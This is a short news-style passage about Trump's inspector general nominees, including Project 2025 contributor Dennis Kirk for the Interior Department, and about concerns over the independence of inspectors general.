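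Trump nominated Priebe for the permanent post eleven days later. Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026) lists him among six nominees now before the Senate. Another is Dennis Kirk, Trump's choice for the Interior Department, who helped write a chapter of Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term. A Democratic congressman said in August that Kirk was working in the inspector general's office before his formal nomination. The office declined to say who had approved this or whether he had access to its investigations.

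By law, presidents must choose inspectors general without regard to political affiliation. Kirk promised senators independent oversight, and the Republican chairman of the committee called him well qualified. Nobody can judge yet how strict he would be, but the leniency of Brazil's politically appointed councillors gives some reason for concern.

*Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) reported in September that some former leaders of the inspectors general's council have proposed changes to the council. Once Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, Trump will need some of their votes to install an inspector general but none to dismiss one.
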